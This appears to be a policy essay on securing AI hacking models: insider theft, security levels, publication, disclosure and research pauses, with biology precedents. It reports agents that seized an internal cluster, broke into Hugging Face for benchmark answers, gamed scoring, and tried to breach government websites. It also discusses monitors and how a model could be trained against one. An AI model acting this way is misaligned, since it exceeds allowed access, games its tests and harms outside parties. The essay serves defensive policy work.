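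An attack model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because they give a thief both the model's skill at attacking and its willingness to attack. Weights have leaked before. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024, an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks seem to have come from people who had permission to hold a copy.

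An insider could also take the training recipe, meaning the exercises, scoring rules and settings that turn a general model into an attack model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass on some of this knowledge. They recommend compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only what their job requires.

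Several recent cases involve information of this kind:

- A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), he took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chips to build a start-up in China. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes program and saved it as PDFs to avoid detection. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year.
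- In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him, and he had entered no reported plea by mid-October.
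- OpenAI also alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched it to Apple, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*.

An insider can misuse a model without stealing it. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took model weights. Anthropic's own monitoring did not catch the misuse, which the company learned of from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained within 90 minutes.

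A laboratory with an attack model accumulates unreported software flaws and exploits for them. The closest precedent is the CIA programmer Joshua Schulte's theft of a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, which he gave to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2017. The CIA's review found that staff had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the tools. The CIA vets its staff much more strictly than AI companies do, and this didn't stop Schulte, so vetting can't replace limits on what each person can access.

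### RAND's five security levels

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government about how to protect model weights. It then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
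|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and malicious employees | Software that hinders copying; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outbound data; occasional integrity tests for staff; four independent layers |
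| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level that covers malicious employees, so a company at SL2 may be well protected against ordinary hackers but have little defence against its own staff. A spy working for a capable state is harder to stop and may require SL4 or SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Specialists have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but building data centres that meet the standard is much harder than writing it.

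The specialists disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software could narrow the disagreement, because most researchers need to run or retrain a model but not read its weights.

Public evidence on the companies' security consists mostly of informed estimates. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 and notes that Anthropic already uses some measures close to SL4, including a list of approved programs and limits on outbound data. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from the threats it covered.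 The current policy requires protection against insiders. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it also recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive.

The estimate of SL3 now looks too high for OpenAI's research systems as they were in July. On 19 July, in a test run separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, agents using another unreleased model gained administrator control of a cluster inside OpenAI. A skilled employee could presumably have done the same. OpenAI has not reported that the agents reached any model weights. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened the protection of Astra's weights in August and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls.

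*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should protect some internal models better than their public ones, to at least SL4. Its examples include models without safeguards and models retrained to be as dangerous as possible. That level of protection is sensible for a capable attack model. OpenAI's framework requires extra protection during development only if a model reaches Critical or seems likely to, and the essay warns that some internal models may never go through the tests.

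### When nothing goes missing

When a vial goes missing, a laboratory can at least suspect theft. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and working as before. As SecurityWeek points out, a company might never know about the theft.

Inventories are weak even in biology, because a thief can take a few spores from a flask and grow more. In 2009 another National Research Council committee warned that counting vials gives a false sense of security. Someone who copies a model has all of it at once, without the skill and equipment needed to grow a pathogen, but still needs expensive computers to run a large model.

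Keeping track of a model's versions is hard, as OpenAI found with an internal research model that only a small number of staff used. By 23 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of on this family of models and locked away the weights. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted it from research access. The next day, staff found another saved version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI moved the family to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys so that old keys would no longer open the files.

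These were the right steps, though they came after the attack. Restricting the model to a few people had limited the danger from staff but did not stop the model itself. And if OpenAI overlooked a version during an emergency search, a copy that an employee had hidden would be even harder to find. The company should delete the research model once investigators no longer need it, because a thief who also got the key could use even encrypted weights.

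A company has a better chance of stopping weights from leaving. The largest models take up terabytes, and one terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the company caps outbound traffic at a megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives it time to notice. Thieves can shorten this by storing each weight less precisely. If that shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the transfer takes about 23 days. The cap only works if it covers all outbound routes together and the company also blocks portable drives, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

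RAND's specialists also disagreed about limits on outbound data. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. An attack model with a few customers sends out much less text than a popular chatbot, so the limits should disrupt its work less. Anthropic already limits outbound data to protect its model weights, and OpenAI now looks for unusually large transfers on its approved connections.

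These limits don't protect exploits or training recipes, which can fit in an email. A laboratory should encrypt each exploit separately, give access only to the people repairing the flaw it uses, and delete it when they have finished.

### Which staff checks suit attack models?

The two-person rule is the most useful measure to borrow. An AI laboratory can apply it by requiring a second approval on a screen, instead of a second person in a protective suit as in biology. Anthropic already uses two-party authorisation to protect weights. A laboratory should require it for copying or decrypting weights, raising the limit on outbound data, removing safeguards, and giving anyone else access. The second person should not report to the first and must understand the request, or approval will become a formality. Each person should use their own hardware key, since AI agents at OpenAI have already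 misused shared logins.

A laboratory should assess the suitability of the few people who can copy the model's weights or change the controls on those weights. An assessor could check their identity, work history, references and conflicts of interest, including large debts or undisclosed work for a competitor. The laboratory would repeat the assessment every few years and whenever someone's role changed. Everyone else would use the model through software that doesn't let them copy it.

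Ongoing monitoring should focus on what people do with the model, because that predicts theft better than their private lives do. The laboratory would record each time somebody opened the weights and what staff asked a version without safeguards to do. Simple alarms are easy to avoid, as Ding showed by copying text instead of files.

Colleagues may notice things that software can't, such as someone asking for access they don't need. Staff should be able to report such concerns to someone outside their team who reviews all the reports about an employee together, which nobody did for Ivins.

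### The rights of staff

Reports from colleagues can also ruin an innocent person. Early in the anthrax investigation, many people told the FBI they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same army laboratory as Ivins. He had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax, but he had an infection that explained them. By August 2002 the FBI's interest in him was widely known. Investigators later established that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and the government agreed to a settlement worth nearly $6 million. A laboratory should therefore keep reports confidential, tell employees the evidence against them before making a lasting decision, and let them appeal to someone outside their team. In the meantime, it can suspend their access to the weights but keep paying them.

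Seeking treatment for a mental illness should not count against anyone, because penalizing it would mainly lead people to hide their problems. The serious warning sign in Ivins's case was his plan to hurt someone.

Some officials want to keep foreign nationals away from the most capable models. Thiergart argues that American laboratories could not do this, because so many of their technical staff are not US citizens and government clearances take too long. Nationality is also a crude test, since Ivins was American, as is Schulte, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit citizens too. The select agent rules bar visitors from a few countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, but let most foreign scientists work with dangerous pathogens after an individual check. AI laboratories should do the same, and pay particular attention to pressure a government could put on an employee's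 relatives abroad.

The most difficult conflict is with protecting whistleblowers, because the monitoring that catches a thief can also identify an employee who has talked to a regulator. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document, and that the company was also unhappy about a memo he had sent to its board criticising its protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him over his security concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, and the same will be true of most such disputes if only the company holds the records.

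A whistleblower rarely needs to take weights or a working exploit. An employee who disagreed with OpenAI's decision to let the June evaluation continue could have explained the problem in a page. Laboratories can therefore forbid all unauthorised copying of weights and exploits, while promising not to punish anyone who describes a danger to the board, a regulator or a lawyer. That promise is credible only if managers cannot search the monitoring records for the person who reported them, so someone outside management should have to approve any search that might reveal a whistleblower's identity.

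## What should be published about attack models?

A laboratory that keeps its weights and exploits from its own staff can still publish a paper that reveals much of what makes them useful. Scientists publish so that others can check and build on their work, but criminals can read the same papers. Biologists argued about this most fiercely in 2011 and 2012, after two groups made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

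### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin wanted to find out whether that could change. Both used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. According to *A Plea for Caution* (February 2012), Fouchier's group altered a complete H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Kawaoka's group put a single H5N1 gene into the 2009 pandemic flu virus. The hybrid also spread through the air but killed none of the ferrets.

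Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The US government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, reviewed both in the autumn of 2011. In December it recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out details that would let someone make the viruses. The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could start spreading between mammals, which had been uncertain until then. But nobody had a system for passing the omitted details to the scientists and officials who needed them.

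In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting at which the authors presented more data and cleared up some misunderstandings. *A Plea for Caution* had described Fouchier's virus as highly efficient at killing ferrets, for example, but none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died. The authors revised their papers, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes.

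The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly deadly and airborne. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help officials who monitor flu in animals, and that other countries might cooperate less if the United States withheld the information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help somebody misuse the research. They doubted that officials could use knowledge of the mutations soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* covers an accusation that NIH had arranged the March meeting to favour publication.

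Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology. He vowed to submit it without a licence but later applied under protest. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the minister for foreign trade granted the licence on 27 April, citing the American board's advice among his reasons. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that an appeal court annulled this ruling on procedural grounds, which left open whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

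All these reviews came too late to do much good. By December 2011 the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his result in general terms, and editors and reviewers had the manuscripts. The board could only recommend how much more to reveal. It concluded that scientists and officials should deal with such dangers early in a project and not wait until "a manuscript is ready for publication". By then, flu researchers had voluntarily paused this kind of experiment.

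An AI laboratory should write a publication plan before it trains an attack model, and the reviewers who approve the training run should approve the plan too. The plan would list which results the laboratory will publish, share only with software maintainers or the government, or keep private. Reviewers could then refuse a run whose main product would be a paper too dangerous to publish.

### A drug-design model that produced nerve agents

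In 2021 the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how people might misuse AI for drug discovery, which the company's scientists had never thought about. Their software designs new molecules and normally penalizes those it predicts to be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

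Nobody made or tested the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but not that the new molecules were poisonous.

The team published the result in 2022 as *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* and withheld details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. In a later talk, Ekins described a surprisingly thorough review process. Spiez approved the text before the team submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then made cuts beyond the team's own. Five months later, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the team.

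Withholding the details was right, because a list of likely poisons would help a poisoner and few defenders would need it. But the most dangerous information was the idea of reversing the score, which can be stated in one sentence. Similar software was freely available, so a competent reader could have tried the idea without the withheld details. The paper also alerted people who could address the problem, and the White House and the FBI both contacted the company. Ekins still asks whether the team should have done the work at all.

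With attack models, the basic idea is already public because OpenAI sells them. The harder decisions concern everything a laboratory learns while making one.

### Who gains from disclosure?

Security researchers have long argued that publishing software flaws makes everyone safer. AI researchers borrowed this argument in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that the argument might not apply to AI. The argument works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it easily. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, and then keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone.

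AI misuse often exploits people's habits instead. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science.

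The more favourable conclusion applies to the software flaws that models like GPT-6 Cyber find. It does not extend to instructions for training such a model, because they would not tell a Linux programmer which line of code to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example from nuclear weapons, where the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

They also point out that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use knowledge but not to discover it. A new research idea mainly helps experts, while code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. An intelligence agency with its own data centres might therefore gain little from the weights of an attack model, while the same weights would greatly increase what a criminal gang could do.

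The following table applies this reasoning to what a laboratory could publish.

| Item | Who gains more | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and purpose | Defenders | Publish, even if it will never sell the model |
| Test scores | Defenders | Publish with the test conditions, but keep the solutions secret |
| Training method | Defenders from an outline, attackers from the full recipe | Publish an outline and any mistakes that other laboratories could repeat |
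| Training data | Attackers | Let vetted researchers study it without taking a copy |
| Weights | Attackers | Keep them secret |
| Flaws found | Attackers until users have the fix, defenders afterward | Tell the maintainers first |

Announcing that a model exists gives thieves little new information, because they could already guess that there is something to steal. Outsiders first heard of OpenAI's internal research model because it had attacked a company. If OpenAI had announced the model earlier, regulators could at least have asked how OpenAI was containing it.

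Publishing a model's scores on hacking tests gives defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it let only selected partners use the model but published a technical account of how it had tested the model's hacking skills. A software company could read the account and hire more people to fix flaws before criminals had a similar model.

Publishing the tests themselves requires more care. *ExploitGym* (2026), the public paper on the benchmark at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, describes tasks that each have a standard prompt, a ready-made environment and a reliable check on the result. This lets laboratories compare their models fairly. But publishing a full benchmark of this kind also gives other laboratories almost everything they need to train a model to hack through reinforcement learning.

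AI agents may also search for the answers, as they did in the July incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the only customer assets they accessed at Hugging Face were solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym tasks, stored in five datasets. An agent also reached a CyberGym-related asset belonging to a customer of Modal, another technology company, through an access point the customer had left open to anyone on the internet. Benchmark creators should therefore publish a description and some sample tasks, keep the rest in reserve, and encrypt the solutions with a key stored separately.

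A full training recipe would mostly help organisations that have the computers to train a model but lack the experience. An account of mistakes is safer to share and probably more useful. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had sometimes rewarded an agent for breaking in and copying an answer. Other laboratories can now check their own exercises for the same fault, while criminals learn very little from the disclosure.

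Laboratories should also be careful about publishing their monitoring tools. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that wrote fake news. It used a detector to filter out the articles recognised as machine-written, and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of a laboratory's monitor could train a model against it in the same way. The laboratory can publish how often its monitor catches bad behaviour without publishing the monitor.

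### Telling the maintainers first

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. They confirm it, write a fix and send it to users, and the finder publishes the details only after that. Many finders also set a deadline, since a company that faces no publicity may never fix the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally publishes after 90 days even if there is no fix.

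OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies this approach to flaws that its models find in other people's software. The company expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems found more flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that the company added in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers check the models' findings before passing them to the overworked maintainers, then help to write the patches.

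Laboratories also want to announce what their models have found. OpenAI published its count of Linux exploits, 948, while the kernel's developers were still fixing the underlying flaws. A count is fairly harmless, but even a vague description of a flaw may not be, because the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find an exploit from little more than a rumour. Until a fix is out, an announcement should give the number and severity of the flaws but not name the part of the program that contains them.

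A recent Linux flaw called Copy Fail is a good test of the claim that disclosure favours defenders. An AI tool made by the security company Theori found it, and Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. About five weeks later, the company published the flaw and a working exploit. CyberScoop reports that the major affected versions of Linux had patches by then. Even so, the US government's cybersecurity agency soon added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers were using. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, counts it among several cases from that spring with "responsible disclosure problems".

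Shevlane and Dafoe's argument depends on fixes reaching users easily. Copy Fail affected every mainstream Linux kernel built since 2017, and installing a new kernel usually requires restarting the server, so many owners put it off. Theori could have announced the flaw and urged people to update, then held back the exploit for another month. Skilled attackers would have worked out the exploit from the patch, but less skilled ones would have had to wait. When an AI model finds hundreds of flaws at once, the laboratory should also stagger its reports, because a 90-day deadline that makes sense for one flaw may be impossible to meet for 300.

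### Grading data by danger

Some biologists want controls on data as well as on papers and pathogens, because an AI model trained on the right measurements might help somebody design a worse virus. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- **Level 0** covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
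- **Level 1** covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells. The provider manages access and logs what users do.
- **Level 2** covers data on traits such as which species an animal virus can infect. Users must prove their identity.
- **Level 3** covers data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment. Users need approval for what they plan to do.
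- **Level 4** covers changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than its known natural forms. The provider screens users in advance.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data and could take away only results that had passed a check. Researchers in England already study patients' records this way.

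Some evidence supports the proposal. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of the researchers behind the proposal retrained it on such viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a few models can predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If that becomes common, restricting the more detailed data at the higher levels will achieve less. The rules would cover only new data, since nobody can recall what is already online. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data "where no one can track who downloads it".

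The closest equivalent for attack models is a record of a successful attack, with the agent's commands, its reasoning and the places where it failed and recovered. A laboratory can train another model to imitate such records. Defenders also want these records to build better detectors. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the July attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

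Attack records should be graded too, but the biological scheme would need two changes. First, there is little point in restricting simple attack records. Restricting data on viruses can keep it scarce because it comes from slow and expensive laboratory work, but anyone with a capable open model and a sandbox can produce simple attack records by the thousand. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* raises a related problem in chemistry, where a government could rebuild a restricted dataset for itself. Second, an attack record's grade should fall over time, because the record becomes less dangerous as people install the fix, though the general technique may still work elsewhere.

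A laboratory could publish the timeline of an attack, its general techniques and the traces that other companies should look for. It could give vetted researchers the full records of attacks that the best open models can already carry out. Records of a leading model breaking into a well-defended system would stay in a trusted research environment, where a security company could train a detector on them and take away only the detector. Someone would have to check the detector for parts of the records, because models can memorise their training data.

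### Checking what a laboratory keeps secret

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a laboratory is hiding a failure or exaggerating a model's powers to advertise it. Anthropic said that Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos to find flaws, had found thousands of serious ones, but few people could check this. Red Hat complained that the project had "shared little actionable information, despite its fanfare".

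One remedy is sealed review, in which outside experts see the secret material and publish only their conclusions. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident worked this way. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Every sealed review should include such a statement, so that readers know how much the redactions matter without seeing what was removed. To check test scores, the reviewers could rerun the model on a sample of tasks they choose.

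With a sealed review, the public still has to trust a few people, and six days is not long for a case with more than 70,000 messages. Laboratories can let anyone check some claims without a reviewer. When a model finds a flaw, the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of the report on it, a short string that a computer calculates from the file. Nobody can work backward from the string to the report, but changing a single letter of the report would produce a different string. Once the flaw is fixed, the laboratory publishes the report, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the laboratory had found the flaw when it said it had.

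Delayed release suits information that is dangerous only for a while. In the days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, executives at other AI companies demanded the details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report after completing its review but gave no date. The report came out in late August, about six weeks after the attack ended, which seems a reasonable time for closing security holes. Without a set date, though, a company can delay an embarrassing report indefinitely. A company should set a release date when it decides to withhold information, and should have to persuade someone outside the company before extending it.

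A delay also loses its value once others can do the same work. In 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to prove that holding the original back was futile. Today's best open models are probably a few months behind the restricted ones, so a laboratory that withholds a training method should expect to gain only months. A laboratory shouldn't set a release date for weights. It could consider publishing them once open models can carry out the same attacks, but it can't know in advance when that will be.

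## What have pauses on dangerous research achieved?

The people in charge of an experiment can stop it until its safeguards are adequate. Flu researchers did this voluntarily in 2012. The US government halted funding for some pathogen research in 2014 and again in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026. The results of these pauses depended less on how long they lasted than on what had to be finished before work could restart.

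### Three pauses in biology

| | Bird flu, 2012 | Funding pause, 2014 | Suspensions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | 39 flu researchers | The White House | President Trump, by executive order |
| What it covered | Experiments that could help H5N1 spread between mammals | Federal funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin |
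| How long it lasted | A year | 38 months | Ongoing since May 2025 |
| What ended it | The researchers declared its aims met | A new review framework | Nothing yet |
| What changed | Safety guidance and American funding rules for these experiments | Department-level review of enhanced pandemic pathogens | A funding ban on one class of research, with reviews still to come for another |

The flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced their pause while the biosecurity board and the journals were still deciding how to handle the two ferret papers. They planned to pause for 60 days so that they could explain the work and governments could discuss it, but the moratorium lasted a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they cited new safety guidance from the World Health Organization and decisions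 by several governments. They asked colleagues working in the United States or with US funding to wait for the US government's funding rules, which came out a month later.

Because the pause was voluntary, it could start at once and cover laboratories in several countries, which no single government could have arranged. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume, and they resumed without a serious estimate of the risk. Twenty-one months after they resumed, the White House stopped funding the same kind of work.

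The 2014 pause had a clearer purpose. According to *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014), Francis Collins, then NIH director, defended the value of the experiments but said their risks "need to be understood better". The pause halted 21 projects. Over the next three years NIH exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The exemptions suggest that officials had stopped too much at first, but had a way to correct the mistake.

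The government learned about the risks during the pause, mainly from Gryphon Scientific's assessment, which took eight of the 38 months. The biosecurity board made its final recommendations in May 2016, but officials took another 19 months to produce the 2017 framework, so the eleven remaining projects spent about half of the pause waiting for officials to write rules. The special panel later reviewed only four projects under those rules. The pause also didn't affect EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus hybrids, because NIH had decided that the pause didn't cover them.

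### Why tuberculosis?

The 2025 suspensions were much broader. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, made its own count that July and found more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. The group strongly opposed the suspensions, but its count agrees with Huxiu's total, so the figure of about 40 is sound. However, it is slightly out of date because NIH has since suspended at least a few more studies.

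Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under the treatment-resistance part of the executive order's definition. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Treatment Action Group says that researchers in other suspended studies were trying to weaken the bacterium.

According to NIH's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged did not meet it. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, decided they should not have made that judgement and had them submit the full list. So NIH suspended projects that might be dangerous, including some its own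 experts had cleared. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

There is a case for stopping every doubtful project for a few weeks while officials work out which ones are dangerous. But NIH had stopped sorting the projects and, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), refused to consider any exceptions. Tuberculosis researchers have now waited well over a year and have no way to show that their work is safe. ASM complained in July 2025 that these projects had already been through a high level of review. Earlier reviewers could have missed something, but a year is plenty of time to check 40 projects again.

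### OpenAI and Anthropic stop training

The AI companies' pauses were shorter and mostly narrower.

| | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, for Astra | Anthropic, after its own incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | The company | The company, after applying its Preparedness Framework | The company |
| What it covered | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models |
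| How long it lasted | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | From 7 August until each piece of work met the controls | Several weeks for the training; some exercises were still on hold at the end of August |
| What ended it | Stronger isolation and monitoring | A move to a more secure environment | New monitors that watch for escape attempts |
| What changed | Monitoring of all training and tests in which models as capable as Sol use tools | Monitoring of everything Astra does with tools | Stricter rules for test environments and outside testers |

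OpenAI's immediate response to the Hugging Face incident was broader than its two-week training pause. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume, and gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new environments. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company had never before paused development over safety.

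OpenAI's brief pause earlier that July, when the package server failed, had achieved little. The staff fixed the visible fault, but the tests restarted without anyone having to explain what the agents had been doing. The later pause worked better because OpenAI used it to look for the cause and to change the environments where the models ran.

The restart on 28 August is harder to judge. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said the company was holding back its largest run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. When OpenAI announced the restart, it said its new safety and security requirements were in place and published encouraging test results for Astra. It did not say what result the run had needed to achieve or who had decided that the evidence was good enough. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

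The separate pause for Astra began before the model had hurt anyone. OpenAI stopped the work that didn't meet its new controls as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability. A threshold written in advance triggered the pause, although OpenAI still decided how much work to stop.

Anthropic's best-designed pause also came before its summer incidents. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Staff had to fix each faulty exercise and have it recertified before using it in another training run. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most teams had done so by early summer. However, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms during the checks.

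After the summer's incidents, Anthropic again lifted a pause in stages. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some of the riskier exercises were waiting for human review, and others for a better monitor.

Instead of stopping, a company can sometimes return a model to an earlier state. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its scoring, and continued from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. A company can also stop only part of an activity. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covers the October disclosure after which Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The evaluations could continue without the connection that had caused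 the harm.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

When Anthropic made these decisions, it no longer had a standing commitment to pause. Its original 2023 policy committed it to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

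Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company's old promise was weaker than many people believed. An escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but decided that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still thought something had been lost, because a company that stops its own work at great cost gives governments convincing evidence that the danger is serious.

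The loss of Anthropic's promise matters less for attack models than it appears to. Hacking was never a formal category in the old policy, so the promise might not have stopped the company from training such a model. Six months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some training anyway. Its argument about competitors is much stronger against a year-long pause than against one of a few weeks.

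### Should laboratories pause the training of attack models?

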